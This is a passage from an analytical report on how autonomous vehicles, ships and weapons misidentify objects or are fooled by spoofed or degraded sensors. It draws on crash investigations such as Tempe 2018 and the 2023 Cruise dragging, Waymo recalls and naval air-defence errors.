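# Shared failure modes of autonomous ships, vehicles and weapons: misidentification, adversarial spoofing and sensor degradation

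## Sensors, software and the three kinds of failure

Autonomous systems are machines that sense their surroundings, choose an action and carry it out without a person deciding each step. They include driverless taxis, cargo ships that steer clear of traffic with nobody on the bridge, drones that hold their position in wind, and missiles that home on a target after launch. These machines differ widely in size, speed and purpose, but they all act on a picture of the world that software builds from sensor readings. That picture can be wrong in three ways. The software may mistake one thing for another. Someone may feed a sensor a false signal or alter an object to fool it. Fog, salt or a cracked lens may degrade a sensor while its readings still look normal.

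### From a reading to an action

*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, describes a chain of software that self-driving cars, ground robots and drones largely share. Perception turns raw readings into objects. Localization works out where the machine is. Tracking links detections of the same object over time into a running record called a track. Prediction extends the track a few seconds ahead, planning picks a path, and control converts the path into steering, thrust or braking. Some newer vehicles replace most of these steps with a single learned network that turns camera images into steering commands. The chain fits those designs less well, and the survey leaves them out.

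A self-driving car is travelling at night with a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. Its lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, receives an echo 200 nanoseconds after firing a pulse. Light travels 60 metres in that time, so the pulse hit something 30 metres away. Each pulse gives one point. Perception software groups a cluster of points into a box, perhaps with help from a camera, and labels the box "pedestrian". Localization then determines whether the box is in the car's lane or on the pavement. This requires lane-level precision, so cars rely heavily on sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one estimate. As new readings arrive, the tracker calculates the difference between each one and the position its motion model predicted, which engineers call the innovation. A small innovation confirms the track, while a large one means that the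 pedestrian has turned or the reading is bad, and its size alone is not enough to tell which. If the predicted paths of the car and pedestrian cross, the planner brakes the car. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car would cover the 30 metres in just over two seconds.

A ship has more time and must look further. Suppose its radar picks up an echo two nautical miles ahead, while a radio message arrives from roughly the same place over AIS, the Automatic Identification System by which ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed. In *NavEYE* (2026), a design for intelligent surface vessels, the software first matches AIS messages to radar echoes, merges each pair, and then links the result to the ships that a camera detects. A wrong match at this stage assigns one ship's identity to another, even if every sensor has worked perfectly. The next step is to calculate the time to the closest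 point of approach, −(**r** · **v**)/|**v**|², where **r** is the other ship's relative position and **v** its relative velocity. If the two ships are approaching head-on at 10 knots each, this is six minutes. The planner then alters course and the autopilot moves the rudder.

A drone's gyroscopes measure its rotation, and PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, runs its low-level controllers 400 times a second, according to Zhang and colleagues. A false gyroscope reading can therefore change the motors' thrust within milliseconds, long before any slower check of the drone's surroundings finishes.

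A homing missile's sensor is its seeker, a camera or radar in the nose. Software compares shapes in the seeker's view with a target's signature, tracks a match and steers the missile towards it. Some missiles lock on only after launch. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs such weapons, describes these missiles as relying on tactics and procedures to make it likely that only targets the operator selected are within the seeker's reach when it switches on. If a similar-looking vehicle has driven into view by then, the missile may lock on to it instead, because the seeker can't detect which vehicle the operator meant to hit.

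Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, a different survey that covers faults in machines of this kind, writes the whole loop in three lines:

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)

yₖ = h(xₖ, vₖ)

uₖ = π(x̂ₖ, rₖ)

Here x is the true state of the machine and its surroundings at step k, u is the command, y is the measurement, and w and v are disturbances to the motion and the measurement, respectively. The controller π pursues a goal r. It never receives x, only x̂, an estimate that software computes from past measurements and commands. Even a flawless controller therefore carries out the wrong action when the estimate is wrong.

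### What each sensor measures, and what it leaves out

Cameras record enough detail to read a road sign or a ship's name. A single camera does not measure distance directly, and a life-size photograph of a cyclist on the back of a van produces much the same image as a real cyclist. Thermal cameras record emitted heat, so they work at night, but *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists hot backgrounds and heavy rain among the conditions that interfere with them.

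Lidar measures shape and distance, to about two centimetres in Liu and colleagues' comparison of ship sensors, but only at short to medium range. Rain, snow, haze, strong light and reflections off water interfere with it. The points it records do not identify the object, and a simple unit cannot distinguish the echo of its own pulse from a well-timed pulse sent by someone else's laser.

Radar does the same job with radio waves, over longer distances and through worse weather. Many radars also measure speed, from the shift in the echo's frequency, but only speed towards or away from the antenna. The picture is coarse. Liu and colleagues give marine X-band radar an angular resolution of half a degree to one degree. At two nautical miles, one degree spans about 65 metres, so two fishing boats abreast can merge into a single echo. S-band radar, with its longer wavelength, copes better with rain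 and resolves less. (Liu and colleagues also write that X-band radar "will fail in poor visibility conditions". That is too strong: their own comparison lists rain and snow as sources of attenuation, and ships use X-band radar in fog every day.)

Inertial sensors measure a machine's acceleration and rotation without an outside signal, which makes them hard to jam. They do not measure position directly, so the machine has to calculate it from these measurements, and small errors accumulate. A constant error b in measured acceleration produces a position error of ½bt² after time t, so an error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the estimated position off by 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten.

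Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS, provide position and precise time. A receiver calculates both from the arrival times of faint satellite signals. It does not detect nearby objects, and an ordinary civilian receiver has little means of checking that a signal came from a satellite.

AIS relays ships' own reports rather than detecting ships directly. Liu and colleagues put its accuracy at about 10 metres, provided the sender's GNSS position is right. A vessel that has switched off its transmitter does not appear on AIS, and a false message looks like a true one. *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026) describes an alternative, the VHF data exchange system. Its publisher, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, expects new regulations for the system to take effect in January 2028.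 The system adds authentication, which can establish who sent a message, but a ship with a spoofed GNSS receiver would still send a wrong position that passes authentication.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems send a coded radio signal to which friendly aircraft and vehicles reply automatically. A correct reply is good evidence of a friend, but a missing reply doesn't reliably indicate an enemy, because civilians without the military codes and friendly forces with broken transponders also fail to reply.

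Sectors lean on these sources very unevenly:

| Source | Road vehicles | Ships | Drones and weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Signs, lanes, lights and road users | Close-range lookout and identification | Target recognition, navigation by landmarks |
| Lidar | Standard on many driverless taxis, absent from some other cars | Berthing and close-range mapping | Obstacle avoidance on some drones |
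| Radar | Distance and speed of traffic | Main long-range sensor in all weathers | Air defence and some missile seekers |
| Inertial | Fills gaps between position fixes | Heading and the ship's own motion | Essential for stability and guidance |
| GNSS | Position, usually with a detailed map | Main source of position, and of the positions in AIS | Navigation, unless jamming rules it out |
| AIS | None | Identity and course of other ships | Naval surveillance and sea drones |
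| IFF | None | Warships only | Military aircraft and air defence |

### Misidentification, deception and degradation

Misidentification means assigning the wrong class, identity or intent to something the sensors have detected, missing something that is there (a false negative), or reporting something that is not (a false positive). A detector gives each candidate object a confidence score, and designers can trade one of these last two errors for the other by choosing the score above which the machine reacts. Lowering that threshold makes a car miss fewer children but brake for more plastic bags. The right threshold depends on the harm each error could cause. For a warship's air defences, a false negative may let a missile through, while a false positive may bring down an airliner.

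Spoofing means feeding a sensor a false signal that it accepts as real. Jamming drowns the real signal in noise, so the receiver gets no usable reading. Spoofing is harder to notice, because a jammed satellite receiver usually loses its position, while a spoofed one keeps reporting a plausible but wrong position. Deception doesn't require a transmitter. An adversarial patch is a printed or projected pattern designed to make a learned vision system err, even though the camera records the scene accurately.

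Sensor degradation is a loss of quality caused by weather, glare, dirt, damage, ageing or a fault, with no attacker needed. Wright (2024), in *Detecting and Defending Against Malicious Attacks to Ship Sensors*, stresses that a degraded sensor still partly works. International rules require a ship's integrated bridge system to raise an alarm when a subsystem fails, but a lidar with a shadow across part of its view has not failed, and built-in tests generally miss anything their designers did not define as failure. Wright uses "degradation" more broadly than this report does, to include deliberate harm by lasers, chemicals and malware.

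Misidentification is an error in a system's output, whereas spoofing, jamming and degradation are problems with its input. It can therefore happen even when the input is good. A network trained without any examples of overturned lorries may miss one in perfect light, through a clean lens, with nobody interfering.

### Accident or attack

Bulusu defines a fault as any deviation in a sensor, actuator or software signal, an error as the resulting deviation in the estimated state, and a failure as the point at which errors breach a safety or mission requirement. Under these definitions an attack is a fault that somebody causes on purpose, although in ordinary use a fault is accidental. The broader definition suits the engineering because the downstream software receives only the signal's value, with no record of what caused it.

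A vehicle's lidar may return no points from where a pedestrian is standing, so its output shows an empty road. Heavy rain can cause this, and so can an attacker whose laser pulses overwrite the genuine returns, as Zhang and colleagues describe.

At sea, a radar may show an echo where there is no vessel. Waves constantly produce such echoes, and Wright lists planting false echoes on a radar screen as a known method of attack.

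A drone's gyroscope may register a rotation that is not happening. Sensors drift with age and temperature, and they can also be attacked. In the RockDrone attack, which Bulusu recounts, a single acoustic tone made the tiny mechanical parts of a gyroscope resonate. This biased the reading, which passed through the estimator to the controller and destabilized the drone.

An air-defence weapon may get no IFF reply from a friendly crewed aircraft because the transponder is dead or because an enemy is jamming the exchange. The US Department of Defense's directive groups these causes together, defining "failure" to include malfunctions and software errors as well as jamming, spoofing and decoys.

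The cause still matters for estimating risk. If two independent sensors each have a one-in-10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, both will fail by accident in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. That calculation doesn't apply if an attacker can reach both sensors, and the attacker can also choose the hour when failure would do the most harm. The system can't count on filtering out the attack as noise either. Standard estimators assume that noise follows a particular statistical pattern, and Bulusu notes that attackers have shaped their disturbances to fit it.

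Sensor data can sometimes be used to distinguish natural degradation from an attack. Wright detected many forms of degradation on a maritime testbed and argues that machine learning can often identify the cause too, since attacks may leave distinctive traces in a signal's timing or frequencies. Identifying the cause is harder than detecting the degradation because it requires training examples of each cause, and because some malware imitates natural wear, for instance by disabling a camera's pixels a few at a time. An experienced watchkeeper can often diagnose such problems, but Wright judges unmanned vessels less able to do so.

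Some breakdowns happen without a sensor fault or an attack. For example, a drone that takes on a heavier load may become unstable if nobody updates its control settings, even if every sensor is working correctly.

### Full autonomy and supervised automation

The word "autonomous" has different meanings across these sectors, and even within one. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticizes writers for routinely conflating semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

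The usual reference for cars is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard with levels from 0 to 5. At Levels 3 to 5, the system performs the complete driving task. At Levels 0 to 2, the person is driving whenever the feature is on, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, according to the summary chart in SAE's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022).

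The IMO calls a ship autonomous if its makers have designed and verified its technology to control actions without human intervention. SWZ Maritime's *IMO adopts first global code for autonomous ships* (2026) describes a range in practice from automation with a crew aboard, through remote control, to vessels that make their own decisions. Few ships sail with no crew. The IMO's new code also expects people to be able to supervise the system and override it. In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which is based on a draft of the code, Friedman (2026) sees a contradiction there and doubts that any function could be completely autonomous in practice.

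The Department of Defense classifies weapons by who selects the targets. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous one engages only targets that an operator has selected. A weapon that fires by itself counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and ready to stop it. Under SAE's scheme, however, a car that steers and brakes by itself while a driver watches does not count as automated driving. Comparisons between sectors will therefore be wrong if they rely on the labels alone.

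Full autonomy is also still rarer in war than its publicity suggests. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 CSIS paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, reports that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small drone takes three to six people, although automatic target recognition and navigation aids are already routine in Ukraine. Bondar and Mande are not quite consistent about whether anyone has fielded full autonomy. They write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone, but later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

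Much of the best evidence therefore comes from crewed ships and from weapons with human operators. It is still relevant to full autonomy because the person usually acts near the end of the process. A crewed ship may carry the same radar, AIS and GNSS receiver as an uncrewed one. Under the department's definition, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track, identify and prioritize targets by itself before the operator chooses among them, and the directive provides for weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. When such a system gives its operator false information, the fault is in sensors or software that a fully autonomous version would also use.

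What happens after that point transfers less well. People catch some of the machine's errors and make others of their own. Menges and Rasheed (2024), in *Digital Twin for Autonomous Surface Vessels*, attribute nearly 80% of maritime accidents to human error and infer that autonomy could make shipping much safer. But that figure leaves out the accidents that people prevented by looking out of the window when the instruments were wrong.

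## How learned perception misidentifies objects on roads and at sea

Engineers usually train a neural network to recognise objects such as pedestrians and fishing boats, rather than write rules for what they look like. The network is a long chain of calculations with adjustable numbers, and it is trained on many thousands of images in which people have drawn a box around each object and named its class. The network predicts the boxes and classes, and a training program measures how far these are from the human labels and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the network works well on images that resemble its training data. Its behaviour on other images is much harder to predict, because its numbers contain no definition of a pedestrian that an engineer could read and check.

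### Boxes, classes and scores

An image reaches the network as a grid of brightness values. Early layers respond to edges and colours, later ones to combinations such as wheels or legs. The last layers lay a coarse grid over the picture. For each cell they output four numbers that fix the position and size of a box, plus a raw score z for each class. Many detectors then convert the raw scores into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

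pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Neighbouring cells often predict boxes for the same object, so a clean-up step keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others that overlap it heavily. In a crowd, this step sometimes deletes the box around a second person.

A lidar detector works much the same way on a cloud of points. The software divides the space around the car into narrow columns, summarizes the points in each, and treats the result as a picture taken from above. It describes each box with seven numbers, three for position, three for size and one for heading.

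Suppose one object gets raw scores of 2.0 for "vehicle", 1.6 for "bicycle" and 1.0 for "pedestrian". Softmax turns these into 49%, 33% and 18%, and the software labels the object a vehicle. A tenth of a second later, the raw score for "bicycle" rises to 2.1 while the others stay the same. The percentages become 40%, 45% and 15%, and the label changes to "bicycle". Hardly anything has changed on the road, but later software that reads only the label receives what looks like a different object.

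A detector's scores can be read as probabilities only if it is calibrated, so that, for example, about 90% of the objects it scores at 0.9 are labelled correctly. Trained networks often give scores that are too high, particularly for unfamiliar objects. Engineers can correct for this with labelled test data, but the correction holds only in conditions similar to those of the test.

### Why detectors err

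A vision system may not recognize a rare object, or a familiar object in a rare position. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, gives the example of a motorcycle lying on the road after a crash. More training images help with each such case, but nobody can list all the cases in advance.

An object's class may also be missing from the training labels. Softmax scores always add up to 1 across the known classes, so an unfamiliar object is still scored as a mix of those classes, sometimes with a high score for one of them. Designers can add a catch-all class such as "other", but the planner must then predict how an object of unknown type is likely to move.

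Learned expectations can override a correct measurement. In March 2023 a driverless Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Cruise blamed a model that had inferred the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus. The model also rejected lidar data that had located the bus correctly.

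The farther away an object is, the fewer pixels it covers, so a perception system has less evidence to identify it. If a camera has a 60-degree horizontal view and produces images 1,920 pixels wide, an object of height H at range R appears roughly 1,663 × H/R pixels tall. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall is 57 pixels tall in the image at 50 metres but only 14 at 200 metres, where a leg is about two pixels wide.

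Reflections can produce false positives. A camera system can mistake a car's reflection in a shop window for a second car. Lidar calculates positions as if each laser pulse travelled in a straight line, so when a pulse bounces off the window, hits a wall and returns by the same path, the lidar places a point behind the window. All of these errors occur naturally, and people can also cause many of them deliberately.

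### When to act on an uncertain detection

A designer can calculate the right threshold from the costs of the two errors. Let p be the probability that a hazard is real. If the machine acts and the hazard is not real, the cost is Cₐ. If it does not act and the hazard is real, the cost is Cₘ. Count correct decisions as costing nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p)Cₐ, and not acting has an expected cost of pCₘ. Acting is cheaper when

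(1 − p)Cₐ < pCₘ

which rearranges to

p > Cₐ / (Cₐ + Cₘ).

In an illustrative case, a car has a penalty of 1 for braking needlessly and 1,000 for hitting a person, so the threshold for braking is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If a weapon has a penalty of 1,000 for firing on something harmless and 100 for failing to fire on a real threat, the threshold for firing is 1,000/1,100, or about 91%. A score of 50% from the same detector should therefore make the car brake and the weapon hold fire.

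A car that braked at a hazard score of 0.1% would be close to undrivable. For each real hazard at that score, it would brake about 1,000 times for nothing, and the driver behind might not react in time. IEEE Spectrum reports that in May 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) told Tesla it had received 758 complaints of "phantom braking" in cars whose human drivers were using assistance features. If the risk of a rear-end collision makes needless hard braking 20 times as harmful, the threshold rises to about 2%. Easing off the accelerator is much less harmful than hard braking, so a car can reasonably do that first, on weaker evidence.

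The formula also leaves out the option of waiting for another reading. Waiting improves p, but it uses up stopping distance.

It also matters which probability p represents. A car has to predict whether something solid will be in its way, and the 49%, 33% and 18% in the earlier example all count towards that probability. Whether the object is a bicycle or a pedestrian affects where it may go next, but the car should hit neither. A weapon can't combine the probabilities this way, because the decision to fire depends on what the object is.

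### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018 a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, but a human operator sat at the wheel with the job of intervening. She was streaming a television show on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's own record of what its software computed:

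| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
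| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane |

The sensors detected her in good time, and the NTSB found no sensor or system faults in the record. The software never labelled her a pedestrian. That alone need not have been fatal, since a bicycle crossing the road is just as much of an obstacle. The worse problem was that each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Velocity cannot be calculated from a single position, so the software treated a newly relabelled object as stationary. When a label lasted long enough to build up a history, the software combined that history with a typical goal for the class, which for vehicles and bicycles was to travel along their lane. It did not predict until the end that she would continue across.

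A correct label alone might not have enabled the system to predict the pedestrian's path. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design did not account for jaywalkers and assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The system could still have predicted her path from her observed movement, but only if it had kept labelling her a pedestrian.

The planning software failed separately from perception. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for a full second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over, but the operator got no alert when it began. When it ended, the software could no longer avoid the crash within its permitted limits, and its designers had ruled out hard braking merely to soften an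 impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour.

Even without the delay, braking would not have reached its permitted maximum in the time left. The limits capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase at 5 metres per second cubed, so reaching the maximum would have taken 1.4 seconds.

Uber's designers put great weight on avoiding needless braking and relied on the operator to respond when the system missed a hazard. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing an action can be technically reasonable in a system under development, where false alarms are normal. It objected to combining that suppression with a design that would not brake solely to make a crash less severe, because the combination removed layers of protection. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated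 driving, partly because the Volvo's radars used the same frequencies as Uber's.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep each object's history when its label changed, removed the delay and quadrupled the limit on how fast braking could build up. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software identified the pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber also told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. That is encouraging but weak evidence about the trade-off, because Uber was then testing only on a one-mile loop, at no more than 25 miles an hour.

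### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi with nobody aboard struck a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to reconstruct the crash and filed the analysis with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). Cruise supplied the data and redacted much of the text, but the findings are largely unfavourable to the company.

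A human driver in the next lane hit the woman 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. Until then, the robotaxi's perception had worked well. It had tracked her as a pedestrian for more than half a minute, and the paths it predicted for her and the other car were consistent with a collision. But the software made an error of prediction. It did not consider that the two might hit each other, so it did not prepare for the consequences.

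Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, draws attention to an earlier decision. While the woman was crossing the robotaxi's own lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour, because a learned model predicted that she would be clear by the time it arrived. The model was right about that. Koopman's complaint is that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. (Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, writes that the car predicted the collision at least seven seconds ahead. The logs don't bear this out: the paths became consistent with a collision between the woman and the other car about 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, and the robotaxi's own collision checker predicted an impact only at 0.4 seconds.)

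The first collision threw the pedestrian onto the other car's bonnet and roof and then into the robotaxi's lane. Because she was tumbling and no longer resembled a pedestrian, the software classified and tracked her only intermittently. The robotaxi braked because the software had detected "occupied space" ahead, a category that does not require identifying the object. The brake command came a quarter of a second before impact and slowed the robotaxi by half a mile an hour.

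Sources disagree on whether the robotaxi could have stopped. Exponent concludes in its summary that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the first impact. Koopman, citing figures from the body of the same analysis, writes that braking when the pedestrian entered the lane would have avoided contact completely. She was then 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead, and the car was travelling at 18.4 miles an hour. Braking at 9 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road, takes 3.8 metres from that speed. The remaining 2.8 metres leave about a third of a second for the software to decide and the brakes to engage. The stop was therefore physically possible, but only if the system reacted almost at once, whereas slowing earlier as a precaution would have made it easy.

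The dragging had different causes. At the moment of contact, the car's own body hid most of the woman from its lidars, which picked up only a raised leg off to one side. The collision software takes the point of impact from the latest track, so it registered a side impact. The car was programmed to make a full emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but after this apparent side impact it was allowed to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but because of a map error the software did not register this, and the car set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. The car finally stopped because a wheel was slipping.

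Exponent concluded that the flickering classification did not contribute to the dragging, since the collision software treats everything that is not a vehicle as a person. The software misjudged the pedestrian's position, and a map error and a permissive rule made the problem worse. Koopman puts more weight on the rule, arguing that a car that has probably just hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her should at least wait for a remote operator before it moves. That seems right, because a rule to wait would work even when perception has failed.

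### Waymo's recalls, 2025 to 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, operates cars without human drivers. Its recalls are mostly software updates, and the notices it files with NHTSA describe each defect in a sentence or two. The notices are less thorough than a crash investigation, but they often contain enough detail to distinguish a failure of perception from a failure of planning.

Cummings counts Waymo's collisions with poles and gates as missed detections, along with cases where its cars drove into flooded roads, and notes that lidar has blind spots with long, thin objects. At a distance, a thin pole can fall between the beams. If the beams are 0.2 degrees apart, the gap between them is 17 centimetres at 50 metres but only 3.5 centimetres at 10 metres. Beam spacing therefore can't explain why a car would keep going until it hits a pole. Either some later step discarded the points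 or the planner misjudged them, and the collision alone isn't enough to tell which.

Waymo's failure on flooded roads was mainly in how the car responded to water it had detected. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo wrote that on faster roads its car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable. Perception still played some part, because lidar can't measure the depth of water, and a puddle and a dangerous flood may look alike from above. Stopping for a puddle does less harm than driving into a flood, so weighing the consequences of each error favours stopping. As an interim remedy, which NHTSA recorded as complete by 20 April 2026, Waymo tightened the weather limits on operation and updated the maps. This narrowed the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the cars are meant to work, while the company developed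 a permanent fix.

Waymo's incidents with school buses also suggest a fault in planning rather than perception. US drivers must stay stopped while a school bus flashes its red lights. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop, then set off again too early. A car that stops for a bus has recognized it, though it might still misread the lights a few seconds later, which would be a perception error. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's software update had failed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

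The freeway closures involved both kinds of error. One car drove past closed ramps on 11 April 2026 and five did so on 19 April, according to the recall notice quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), it said the cars might fail to recognize a construction zone and/or wrongly prioritize avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo began releasing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June, according to a copy of the recall data titled *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*.

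By November Waymo cars had again entered active construction zones, though the company reported no collisions or injuries. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company halted freeway driving nationwide and filed another recall before it had a remedy. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the new recall covers all 4,488 of the company's vehicles. The problem may be hard to fix partly because a closure is an arrangement of cones, barrels, signs and parked trucks that differs each time, rather than a single object. Even if a detector correctly detects every cone, the software can still fail to conclude that the lane is closed.

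A second recall filed the same day concerned police officers directing traffic. It came after a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, something briefly obstructed the officer, and a collision followed, according to Claims Journal. This resembles the Tempe crash more than the flooded roads, because the car had the right information and apparently did not keep it when the view changed. Waymo completed the update for this recall on 6 November.

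Federal investigators are also examining a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Until they publish findings, the crash cannot reliably be attributed to perception or planning.

### Small craft, waves and glare

Ships can use the same kind of detector, trained on boats, buoys and swimmers, but the distances are much greater. With the camera described above, a kayaker who rises one metre above the water is eight pixels tall at 200 metres and less than one pixel tall at a nautical mile. A ship making 12 knots travels 200 metres in 32 seconds, and many cargo ships are more than 200 metres long. A lens with ten times the magnification would make the kayaker about as tall in the image at a nautical mile as the original lens does at 200 metres. However, its field of view is only about six degrees, so the ship needs another way to find where to point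 it. This usually has to be radar, because kayaks seldom carry AIS transmitters.

Radar has its own threshold problem. Waves return echoes, known as sea clutter, and the software reports a target only where an echo exceeds some level. In a standard textbook model, where both kinds of echo fluctuate at random and the target's average echo is S times as strong as the clutter, the chance of detecting the target on one sweep is

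P(detection) = P(false alarm)^(1/(1+S)).

If a radar's false-alarm chance is set at one in a million for each patch of sea, a small boat whose echo is ten times as strong as the waves' shows up on only 28% of sweeps. Accepting 100 times as many false alarms raises this to 43%. A radar that divides the sea out to six nautical miles into patches of 30 metres by one degree has about 133,000 patches, so the higher false-alarm rate could produce 13 false echoes on every sweep. Real seas are often worse than this model, because breaking waves produce occasional strong echoes. On a crewed ship, a watchkeeper can adjust the clutter control and check by eye.

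Where sunlight reflects off the water, camera pixels reach their maximum value. A white hull in front of the glare then has the same pixel value as its background, so no threshold can separate them. On calm water, a boat's reflection may stretch its bounding box downwards, which can distort the distance estimate if the software bases it on where the hull meets the water.

These conditions also make published detection scores easy to misread. Benchmarks usually count a detection as correct if its box overlaps the human-drawn box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a common minimum is 0.5. Shifting a 100-by-100-pixel box three pixels horizontally and three vertically still leaves an overlap of 0.89. The same shift leaves a ten-by-ten-pixel box with an overlap of 0.32, which counts as a miss, even though a detection three pixels off would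 still be accurate enough to warn a ship.

An average can also make a detector look safer than it is. If a detector finds 95% of the 900 large vessels in a test set but only 40% of the 100 small craft, it finds almost 90% overall. A score for a ship's detector is therefore informative only alongside the size and range of the objects, the sea state and the light.

Trackers at sea can also lose an object's history when radar detects it only intermittently. Suppose a tracker deletes any object it misses on three sweeps in a row. A boat that appears on 28% of sweeps has a better than one-in-three chance of being missed on any given three in a row, which take about seven seconds on a radar that turns 24 times a minute. When the boat reappears, the software has to work out its course from scratch.

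## How weapon systems mistake friends and civilians for threats

A self-driving car should avoid a cyclist whoever the cyclist is, but the crew of an air-defence system must also work out whose aircraft they are tracking and what its pilot means to do. They cannot determine either from the type of aircraft alone. The United States and Kuwait both fly the F/A-18, for instance, and an enemy fighter may be on a routine patrol. Radar does not measure allegiance or intent, so crews infer them from indirect signs, any of which can mislead.

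The best-documented mistakes come from crewed warships and from missile batteries with human operators. In none of them did a machine act without people.

### From a radar echo to a decision to fire

Air defence usually starts with a radar track, to which the software assigns a number. A track may reveal little about the object. On USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an airliner in 1988, radar operators could not judge an aircraft's size, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

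The ship then sends an IFF query. Aircraft can reply in several modes. Mode III carries the codes that civil air traffic controllers assign, but military aircraft can send it too, so a Mode III reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is civilian. Mode II is military. Mode IV and its successor, Mode 5, are encrypted, so only friendly forces can answer correctly. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the Aegis combat system automatically sends a Mode 5 challenge before a missile shot, and that a valid reply blocks the shot. If a fault loses the reply, this safeguard does not block the shot.

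Ships and aircraft also share tracks by radio. On Link 16, the main American and allied data link, each aircraft regularly sends its identity and position. Software on the ship has to match that message to one of its radar tracks, a step called correlation. Suppose a jet flying at 450 knots reports its position and then begins a turn of three degrees a second. If the report is ten seconds old when the ship uses it, and the software assumes the jet flew straight, the predicted position is about 600 metres off. A second aircraft nearby may then be the closer match and receive the "friendly" label, leaving the jet that sent the message without one.

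Crews next look at the aircraft's speed, height and route, and whether it is climbing or descending, but military and civilian aircraft overlap on these measures. In the Persian Gulf in 1988, Iranian F-14 fighters patrolled at 350 to 400 knots, while Airbus airliners climbed at 350 to 370. Iranian military aircraft also sometimes followed civil air routes.

Finally, a person or an automated system classifies the track and decides whether to fire, a decision that depends heavily on the rules for doubtful cases. Eyer writes that ships in a strike group under air attack must shoot down anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Under that rule, a missing IFF reply can be enough to make an aircraft a target, even though it is weak evidence of an enemy.

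### Rare enemies and false alarms

A system is following 100 tracks, two of them hostile. It flags 95% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 2% of the others, so on average it flags 1.9 hostile tracks and 1.96 harmless ones (2% of 98). About 49% of flagged tracks (1.9/3.86) are hostile, even though both error rates look low.

The same calculation in odds shows where the number comes from:

odds after the sign = odds before × P(sign | hostile) / P(sign | harmless)

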